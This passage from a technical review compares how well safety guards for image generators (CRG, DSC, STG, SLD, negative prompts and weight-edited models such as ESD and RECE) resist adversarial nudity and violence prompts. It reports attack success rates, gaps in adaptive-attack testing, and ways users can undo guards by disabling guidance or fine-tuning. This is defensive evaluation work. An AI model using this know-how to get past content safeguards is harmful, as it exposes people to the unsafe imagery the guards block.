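In Dynamic Negative Guidance, a temperature setting controls how quickly the probability reacts. The table above uses 1.5. At 2.0, the success rate fell to 12.6% on P4D, 7.0% on UnlearnDiffAtk and 7.9% on MMA-Diffusion. The MMA-Diffusion rate is less than half of CRG's 16.4%, though CRG could also reach 7.9% with a lower threshold. This stronger version of Dynamic Negative Guidance changed harmless pictures more, with an FID of 57. CRG's main advantage over it is therefore less damage to ordinary images, and CRG also has lower success rates on P4D.

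### Newer models and violence

Choi and colleagues also tested the guards on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, with these success rates for nudity:

| Guard | SDXL, P4D | SDXL, UnlearnDiffAtk | SDXL, MMA-Diffusion | SD3, P4D | SD3, UnlearnDiffAtk | SD3, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% |
| SAFREE | 43.7% | 23.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
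| Negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% |
| CRG | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% |

CRG had the lowest rate or tied for it in every column, so its benefit is not limited to one old model. But the older guards also did better on the newer models. A negative prompt let through 45.3% of MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 6.4% on SDXL. Both newer models also produced less nudity without a guard, probably in part because the recorded prompts were less suited to them. The low rates therefore don't show that newer models are harder to attack with prompts made for them. CRG also needed different settings, including a $k$ 64 times as large on Stable Diffusion 3.

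On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25% to 30% of Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts still succeeded against CRG, depending on the version of the prompt set. The rates were 63% to 76% for a negative prompt and 35% to 40% for Dynamic Negative Guidance. The unsafe text was "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded". Violence is a loose concept that such a short list may not fully cover, and some of the successes counted against CRG may be false alarms from Q16.

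The same experiments also show that a better rule for strength can't make up for an unsafe text that describes the wrong kind of content. When CRG used only the violence words, 83.4% of the P4D nudity prompts succeeded, slightly below the 85.4% that succeeded with no guard. With only the nudity words, between 87% and 91% of the violence prompts succeeded.

Checking for both concepts one after the other let through 4.6% of P4D prompts and 22% to 26% of the violence prompts. Generating an image this way took 6.4 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for CRG with one concept and 3.2 seconds without a guard. Harmless pictures also changed more.

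### A different control rule

*Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC) keeps SLD or SAFREE in place and adds a second correction, with its own rules for when and how to apply it. At each step, DSC compares possible corrections by how well they match the evidence of unsafe content and how compatible they are with the rest of the prompt. It also checks how much of the picture the correction covers and how much it overlaps with content that should be preserved.

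DSC can then apply a direct correction or one that leaves out part of the overlap with harmless content. If neither passes the thresholds, only the original safeguard applies. DSC starts fading out its correction after 72% of the steps, when the picture is nearly complete.

The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared it with Safety-Guided Flow, another addition to existing safeguards, which steers away from unsafe reference material. These are attack success rates for nudity:

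| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

DSC uses predictions that the original safeguard already makes, which for SLD are those for the user's prompt, the unsafe text and no text. The fall from 88.1% to 16.9% therefore suggests that these predictions contained enough information to stop most of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, but that SLD's rule for using them was poor. As with CRG, improving the rule made a large difference without a better description of the unsafe content.

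The result doesn't depend only on NudeNet. Five PhD students rated all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images for each version without knowing which method had made them. They judged 15.3% unsafe for SLD with DSC and 44.1% for SLD with Safety-Guided Flow. NudeNet had found a smaller gap because it missed many of the unsafe images from Safety-Guided Flow. The researchers also set DSC's parameters on separate prompts and used them unchanged in every test, which makes overfitting less of a concern than for CRG.

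It is harder to tell which part of the rule made the difference. On SAFREE, replacing any one stage of DSC with SAFREE's normal behaviour raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%. The largest rise came from removing DSC's control over the strength and timing of its correction, and the smallest from removing its method of collecting evidence. Every stage therefore seems to matter, including the control of strength and timing.

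The gains were again smaller for violence. On CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of unsafe content, DSC lowered SLD's average rate of inappropriate images from 17.0% to 13.1%, but its rate for violence fell only from 21.7% to 19.0%. SAFREE's rate for violence fell more, from 20.6% to 14.6%.

DSC seems to achieve its results without degrading ordinary images. Adding it to SLD improved FID on photo captions from 36.47 to 32.68, though this was still worse than the unguarded model's 25.04. Adding it to SAFREE took about 0.16 seconds more per image.

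### Checking the picture instead of the text

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a method, STG, that gets its evidence from the picture. At each chosen step, the software estimates what the finished image will look like and gives that estimate to a detector. If the image looks unsafe, the software changes the prompt's embedding $c$ in the direction that should make the result safer:

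$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the estimated finished image, $g$ is its safety score and $\rho$ sets the size of the change. For nudity, the score comes from NudeNet, so a prompt can't evade the guidance merely because its wording or noise prediction differs from that of a fixed text. For violence, the score measures how closely the image matches the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", so the guidance still relies on one description.

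The researchers tested the violence version on four newer models with Ring-A-Bell prompts. At the strictest setting they report for each, the share of images judged unsafe fell from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 96% to 23% on SDXL. On LCM, whose four steps are too few for SLD's usual warm-up, it fell from 98% to 20%. GPT-4o judged the images using a broad question about whether an image might be offensive or cause anxiety, so these rates are not comparable with CRG's.

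NudeNet both guides and scores the nudity version of STG, which could make STG look better than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with another classifier, and STG still did better than the other methods when all of them changed the images by similar amounts. Guiding from the image avoids relying on a bad description, but it doesn't guarantee an effective correction. When Choi and colleagues tested STG, 33.1% of P4D prompts and 58.4% of MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded. STG did about as well as a negative prompt on P4D and worse on MMA-Diffusion.

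STG also needs a lot of graphics memory, because the software has to trace the detector's score back through the image network. It used 45 GB in the main setup, compared with 8 GB without a guard. Lower-precision arithmetic reduced this to 23 GB.

### No test against an adaptive attacker

In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises new prompts against the specific defence being tested. None of the experiments above tested the new guidance rules this way. They used prompts that other researchers had optimised against a text encoder, an unguarded model or an older guard, so the new rules' worst-case failure rates are unknown.

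The STG paper came closest to an adaptive test. It used Concept Inversion to learn an embedding to get past a DUO model, then checked whether adding STG would stop it. STG did better than the other forms of guidance added to DUO, but the paper doesn't report that the search took STG into account. This can matter, since Concept Inversion failed against a negative prompt until Pham and colleagues included the guidance in the search.

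Choi and colleagues acknowledge that CRG may remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They describe its presence estimate as a proxy for the concept the operator named, not a definitive measure of harmful content. In their tests, the estimate rose and fell with NudeNet's score on images from P4D, MMA-Diffusion and ordinary captions. An attacker would look for exceptions in which the image is unsafe but the estimate stays below the threshold, because CRG would then make no correction.

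DSC may have a similar weakness, since a prompt that led it to reject both kinds of correction would leave only the original SLD or SAFREE. With STG, an attacker might find images that NudeNet scores as safe but people would consider unsafe. The rules allow such failures, but prompts that cause them could be difficult to find. The new guards may well be harder to attack than the old ones, but measuring how much harder would require a direct test.

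A fair test of CRG or DSC would search for adversarial prompts both with the guidance on and with it off, since P4D did better with it off. It would also allow the same number of attempts against each defense and report the highest success rate.

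## Side-by-side tests of guided and weight-edited models

Researchers can run the same recorded prompts through many safety methods, but this doesn't test how well a method resists an attacker who adapts to it. In recent tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) let through more nudity than most weight-edited models, while an ordinary negative prompt blocked it about as well as some of them. The size of these differences varies greatly between papers, and the methods often rank differently on violence.

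### Recorded nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Choi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing CRG, their own form of guidance, alongside older forms of guidance and five weight-edited models. One of the five, Concept Ablation (CA), fine-tunes a model to treat the unwanted concept like a more general, harmless one. The three Ring-A-Bell columns are for adversarial prompts of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. An image counted as unsafe if its NudeNet score was above 0.6.

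| Guard | Ring-A-Bell, 16 | Ring-A-Bell, 38 | Ring-A-Bell, 77 | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 92.6% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| SLD Medium | 95.6% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
| SLD Strong | 92.6% | 92.6% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% |
| SLD Max | 78.9% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| Negative prompt | 21.1% | 21.1% | 16.8% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% |
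| ESD | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| MACE | 13.7% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| UCE | 15.8% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 29.8% | 12.0% | 36.4% |
| RECE | 8.4% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 37.7% | 15.5% | 69.5% |
| CA | 60.0% | 68.4% | 65.3% | 63.6% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

SLD Medium did no better than an unguarded model, and even SLD Max let through most of the prompts in every set. The negative prompt did far better than SLD, and it also beat CA on all six sets, ESD on UnlearnDiffAtk, and RECE on P4D and MMA-Diffusion. In this test, performance differed more between the two forms of guidance than between the negative prompt and a typical weight-edited model.

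RECE repeats UCE's edits to make them more thorough. This helped against Ring-A-Bell, but surprisingly, RECE let through almost twice as many MMA-Diffusion prompts as UCE did. MACE was the most consistent, with rates between 12.7% and 17.9%. It also changed harmless pictures the most, with an FID of 67.5 relative to the unguarded model's images, compared with 51.7 for the negative prompt.

### Why white-box attacks gave a different order

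When Chin and colleagues ran P4D directly against each safeguard, its two versions together bypassed ESD on 67% of prompts and SLD Max on 53%, though several features of the test put ESD at a disadvantage.

The starting prompts used to attack ESD included many that SLD had already failed on. When Zhang and colleagues attacked both defenses with the same nudity prompts, SLD Max failed slightly more often than ESD.

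The tests also differ in the number of images. P4D counted a success if any of three images contained nudity, while the recorded-set tests seem to have used one image per prompt. P4D-N defeated ESD on 51% of prompts, and its successful prompts worked from about 74% of new random starts, which suggests a rate of roughly 37% for single images. The same calculation for SLD Max gives 25% when the search included the guidance and 39% when it didn't. So if the test had counted single images and used the search without guidance against SLD, the attack would have had about the same success rate against both guards, even with the unequal starting prompts.

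Recorded prompts also tend to favour ESD, because P4D prompts that defeat SLD Max rarely work on ESD, while the reverse is common. ESD may therefore resist prompts built to attack a different guard much better than it resists a direct attack. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), ESD's failure rate, apparently for nudity, is 26% with Ring-A-Bell, which creates prompts without using the guarded model, but 75% with P4D and 80% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

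### One guard, very different scores

Choi and colleagues' low rates for ESD don't match other recent results. *Decoupled Safety Control*, which introduced DSC, and Kil, Nam and colleagues' *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also tested ESD and RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second paper proposes EBSG, a form of guidance that corrects different regions of a picture separately. The next table compares the NudeNet results in the three papers. The SLD row shows results for SLD Max from the CRG and EBSG papers, while the DSC paper lists only "SLD".

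| Guard | Ring-A-Bell: CRG paper | Ring-A-Bell: DSC paper | Ring-A-Bell: EBSG paper | MMA-Diffusion: CRG paper | MMA-Diffusion: DSC paper | MMA-Diffusion: EBSG paper | P4D: CRG paper | P4D: EBSG paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–93% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| SLD | 69–80% | 48.1% | 49.4% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 82.2% | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| ESD | 2–5% | 45.6% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 62.8% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 69.5% |
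| UCE | 12–16% | – | 53.2% | 36.4% | – | 89.9% | 29.8% | 79.5% |
| RECE | 4–10% | 17.7% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 37.7% | 13.9% |

ESD's rate on Ring-A-Bell is 2% to 5% in one paper and 45.6% in another. Both teams used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, so the detector threshold can't explain the difference. Kil and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, and their rates for ESD are also much higher than Choi and colleagues', even though raising the threshold can only lower the rate for a given set of images. The CRG and DSC papers used the same sampler with 50 steps, so the sampler can't explain the gap between them either.

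The papers used different subsets of Ring-A-Bell. The DSC team ran 79 prompts, and 36 defeated ESD. Choi and colleagues appear to have used 95 prompts of each length, with at most five successes. Even if all five were in the smaller set, they would make up only 6% of it. The smaller set was also easier for the unguarded model, so it doesn't look like a selection of unusually strong prompts.

The most likely explanation is that the teams tested different ESD models. ESD is a training procedure, and the resulting model depends on which words the developer erases, how long training lasts and which layers it changes. ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u edits the others. In *SACE* (2026), a study of Infinity, a newer image generator, 45% of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against ESD-x and 67% against ESD-u, the same rate as with no guard. Infinity works differently from Stable Diffusion,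 so the gap may differ there, but the result shows that the choice of version can greatly affect how many prompts succeed.

The choice of words also affects UCE's results. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that the best description of nudity varied with the image model and the editing method. More specific terms helped the paper's own method on larger models but made UCE worse, so the researchers kept the word "nudity" for UCE. Different wording could account for some of UCE's increase from 36.4% to 89.9% on MMA-Diffusion, though none of the papers tested this.

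SLD's scores on MMA-Diffusion and P4D vary much less between papers, probably because SLD needs no training and has published settings, so different teams can run it in nearly the same way. The size of its disadvantage therefore depends mostly on how well each team edited the competing models. On P4D prompts in the CRG paper, SLD Max trails ESD by 64 percentage points and UCE by 49. In the EBSG paper, it trails ESD by only two points and beats UCE by eight.

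Hsu and colleagues found a 36% rate for ESD on Ring-A-Bell, close to Kil and colleagues' figure, so the very low rate looks like the exception. It may still be correct if the ESD model tested was unusually good. RECE's advantage over SLD is better established, since RECE had the lower rate in every comparison in the table.

### Samplers and random variation

Neither the DSC paper nor the EBSG paper tested an ordinary negative prompt, so its good results in 2026 come mainly from the CRG paper. Choi and colleagues repeated part of their test with another sampler, DPM-Solver++, which adds no new randomness during generation. The negative prompt's failure rate rose from 45.3% to 59.8% on MMA-Diffusion and fell from 33.8% to 29.8% on P4D. They didn't retest SLD or the weight-edited models with this sampler, so the ranking of the guards might also differ under it.

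Repeating a test with the same settings changes the result. Kil and colleagues ran SLD Max three times on three prompt sets, and the standard deviation was between 4.0 and 4.8 percentage points. With 79 prompts in a set, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 11 points. A lead of two or three points on Ring-A-Bell is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### What counts as nudity

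NudeNet labels individual body parts, and researchers choose which labels count as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a clothed person in sandals could count as nude.

*OrthoEraser* (2026) counts the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from ordinary I2P prompts. There were 646 without a guard, 212 with SLD Medium, 186 with UCE and 121 with ESD. Of ESD's 121 detections, 88 were feet, bellies or armpits, and only 20 were genitals or female breasts, compared with 45 of UCE's 186. The breakdown for SLD looks wrong, because it lists only one foot but 72 exposed female genitals, compared with 21 for the unguarded model. The numbers may have been entered under the wrong headings, so only the total is useful for SLD.

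Kil and colleagues scored the same images with two judges and showed how much the results depend on the judge. The second judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can describe and classify pictures. For nudity, it sorted images into four groups: no person, a clothed person, partial nudity and full nudity. They counted partial nudity, such as someone topless but wearing trousers, as acceptable. The table also includes SDD, another method that fine-tunes the image model to suppress a concept.

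| Guard | P4D: NudeNet | P4D: full nudity | P4D: no person | Ring-A-Bell: NudeNet | Ring-A-Bell: full nudity | Ring-A-Bell: no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| SLD Medium | 86.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| SLD Max | 71.5% | 25.8% | 6.6% | 49.4% | 31.6% | 11.4% |
| ESD | 69.5% | 31.1% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| SDD | 63.6% | 24.5% | 3.3% | 25.3% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
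| UCE | 79.5% | 65.6% | 0.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% | 3.8% |
| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% |

On P4D, SLD Max's failure rate falls from 71.5% to 25.8% when only full nudity counts as a failure, slightly better than ESD's. SLD Max seems to have turned many fully nude figures into partly dressed ones. It would therefore suit an operator who wants to prevent only the most explicit pictures better than one who wants to prevent all nudity.

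RECE almost eliminated full nudity, but nearly half of its Ring-A-Bell images contained no person. None of the images that did contain people showed full nudity, so the empty scenes don't fully explain its low rate. The missing people still make the model less useful to users, and NudeNet can't measure this because it would score an empty room and a clothed person as equally safe.

The second judge is also imperfect. Its labels matched those of most human raters on 93% of 43 sexual images, once the researchers merged the clothed and partly nude groups. Across eight kinds of harmful content, however, people agreed with its rating for only 32 of the 85 images it placed in the most serious category, so it probably overstates serious failures. Other automatic judges also disagree with each other. In the DSC paper, different classifiers labeled between 6.9% and 17.4% of the same set of images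 unsafe, while people judged 13.1% unsafe.

### An independent benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from researchers presenting a new guard and using older ones as baselines. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an exception because it does not propose a guard. The researchers gathered prompts from four existing collections, including I2P and MMA-Diffusion, and ran each one on unguarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 from several random starts. For the main test, they kept prompts that produced unwanted content in at least four out of five images. This left 1,539 nudity prompts and 991 "harm" prompts, which cover violence, suicide, hate and harassment.

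| Guard | Nudity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 76.8% |
| Negative prompt | 20.8% | 45.5% |
| SLD | 41.7% | 31.4% |
| ESD | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| UCE | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| MACE | 3.7% | 27.1% |
| SDD | 3.8% | 20.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 79.9% | 72.4% |

For nudity, the order broadly matches Choi and colleagues' results, with the negative prompt between SLD and the better weight-edited models. The large number of prompts keeps the statistical error to about one or two points. But the benchmark only partly tests evasion, because many of its prompts come from people who weren't trying to get past a safeguard.

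Two of the weight-edited models, MACE and SDD, outperformed both forms of guidance in both categories. But Ren and colleagues found that removing nudity with either method lowered image quality more than most alternatives did. MACE's result for harm is uncertain because the paper's main text gives it as around 55%, about twice the figure in the detailed results. Forget-Me-Not, which also edits weights, hardly worked.

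The researchers also compared the effective prompts with their full collection, which includes many prompts that only occasionally produce harmful images. With the full collection, about 41% of the harmful content remained under a negative prompt and 64% under ESD. With only the effective prompts, 57% and 67% remained. (The paper labels these percentages as content removed, but its other results show that they measure what remained.) The negative prompt's advantage over ESD therefore fell from 23 points to about 11 just because the researchers left out the weaker prompts.

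### Why a negative prompt can beat SLD on nudity

Schramowski and colleagues found the opposite in their original test, which used ordinary prompts from I2P. Adversarial prompts may be better than ordinary prompts at shutting the gates in SLD's Medium and Strong settings, and negative prompting has no such gates.

This doesn't explain the poor results for SLD Max. Its gates are nearly always open, so given the same unsafe text, it should steer the image away from that text at least as strongly as a negative prompt does.

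The unsafe text is therefore a more likely cause. Schramowski and colleagues gave both guards the same broad list of harms, whereas Choi and colleagues used a negative prompt of seven terms, all about nudity or sex. If Choi and colleagues left SLD's standard list in place, their negative prompt described what to avoid much more precisely than SLD's list did.

Other results fit this explanation. Hsu and colleagues' negative prompt, which also listed only words about nudity, did somewhat better than SLD Max on Ring-A-Bell, while Yu and Moon's, which had to cover several kinds of harm, did much worse. Choi and colleagues also tried their seven terms in SAFREE and TraSCE, two guards that normally use different lists, and both improved on every set of adversarial prompts. They didn't report the same experiment with SLD, which would be the most direct test.

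### Why violence can rank differently

SLD did better than the negative prompt, ESD and UCE on the harm prompts in Six-CD, although it had done worse than all three on nudity. Kil and colleagues found something similar with 60 violent prompts from I2P, where Q16 flagged 15% of images from SLD Max, 28% from RECE and 63% from UCE, compared with 72% without a guard.

A long list of harms may help here, because a text that mentions several kinds of violence is more likely to match a given picture. Ren and colleagues suggest that methods such as ESD do poorly because a developer can only give them a limited number of words, which can't cover all the words people might use to describe harm. That could explain why the same methods do well on nudity, which is a narrower concept.

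The choice of detector may exaggerate SLD's advantage. When Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to evaluate images from the same violent prompts, it classified 68.3% of SLD Max's images and 65.0% of RECE's as acceptable and relevant, a difference of two images across 60 prompts. UCE scored 36.7%, the same as no guard.

For self-harm, the two judges' results differed much more. Q16 flagged only 13% of SLD Max's images, the best result in the test, but the second judge rated just 5% as both relevant and free of clear self-harm. The rest either clearly showed self-harm or lacked any related content, such as people or medical scenes. Because Q16 flagged so few images, most of the rest were probably unrelated, so SLD Max may have made its images safe largely by leaving the subject out.

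For violence, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk also defeated ESD more often than they defeated SLD Max. But this result doesn't generalize to all weight-edited models, because MACE and SDD did better than SLD in Six-CD.

### Models trained to resist adversarial prompts

ESD and UCE date from 2023, and developers have since tried to make edited models harder to attack. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) lists RACE, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO as methods that search for adversarial prompts or embeddings during editing, then train or edit the model to resist them. Ordinary ESD has no such step, so it does not represent the strongest weight-edited models well.

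This kind of training helps against some attacks. AdvUnlearn resisted both ICER and UnlearnDiffAtk much better than ESD did, but ReLAPSe still recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn on 94% of prompts.

TRCE, a newer weight-editing method, also did well in Kil and colleagues' tests on ordinary I2P prompts. With seven kinds of harm suppressed at once, 67% of TRCE's images were acceptable and relevant, compared with 44% for SLD Max, 35% for UCE and 29% for RECE. This is evidence that weight editing has improved, but it doesn't show that TRCE would withstand an adaptive attack.

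The comparison is still uneven because researchers have tested hardened weight-edited models against new attacks optimised for them, but have tested the newest forms of guidance mostly with recorded prompts. CRG's 2.6% failure rate on P4D is lower than that of any weight-edited model in Choi and colleagues' table, but AdvUnlearn's failure against ReLAPSe is a good reason not to assume that such a low rate will hold against new attacks.

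### Image models newer than 2022

Nearly all the direct comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Choi and colleagues tested negative prompts on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, but left out SLD and weight-edited models. Kil and colleagues tested UCE and RECE on Stable Diffusion 3, but left out the two older forms of guidance, negative prompts and SLD. The SACE study tested only weight edits on Infinity.

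Six-CD is the exception. Ren and colleagues ran five guards on Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, and guidance did better than weight editing.

| Guard on Stable Diffusion 3 | Nudity | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 63.7% |
| Negative prompt | 7.1% | 46.7% |
| SLD | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 13.8% | 62.8% |
| SDD | 13.1% | 63.5% |
| SPM | 18.0% | 63.3% |

SPM, which adds a small trained component to suppress a concept, had no measurable effect here, and ESD and SDD barely reduced harmful images. SDD had been one of the most effective defenses on the older model, with rates of 3.8% for nudity and 20.2% for harm.

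One possible reason is that these methods were designed for the older architecture. Stable Diffusion 3 uses additional text encoders and a different image network, which processes text and image together in joint attention layers. Guidance is easier to transfer because it needs only the final noise or velocity predictions. Better-adapted weight edits might do much better. The nudity result is also less informative because the unguarded model produced so little nudity from these prompts. Still, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results are a poor basis for assuming that weight editing will be safer on a newer model.

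### What an operator can change, and what a user can undo

Some weight edits are now almost as convenient as guidance, which is known for its flexibility. Ren and colleagues report that UCE took about nine seconds to remove one concept and 48 seconds to remove 100, while ESD needed more than an hour. A completed edit adds no overhead to generation. In their tests, SLD took 10.3 seconds per image, compared with about 7 for the negative prompt and 6 for ESD.

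Weight editing also handles long lists of concepts better. When the researchers tried to remove 100 copyrighted characters from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier still found them in 81% of images with a negative prompt and 75% with SLD, but in fewer than 1% with UCE. A single unsafe text can't hold 100 names because the text encoder accepts only 77 tokens. A few broad harms do fit, so the limit matters more for characters and celebrities than for nudity or violence.

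Neither approach gives lasting protection once somebody has a copy of the model. Users can turn guidance off. They can't do that with edited weights, but they can fine-tune the model on pictures of the removed concept or download the original Stable Diffusion weights. Editing therefore makes a particular file harder to misuse, which is useful if the developer never releases the original. On a hosted service, users can change neither the sampler nor the weights, so this difference disappears and resistance to adversarial prompts matters more.
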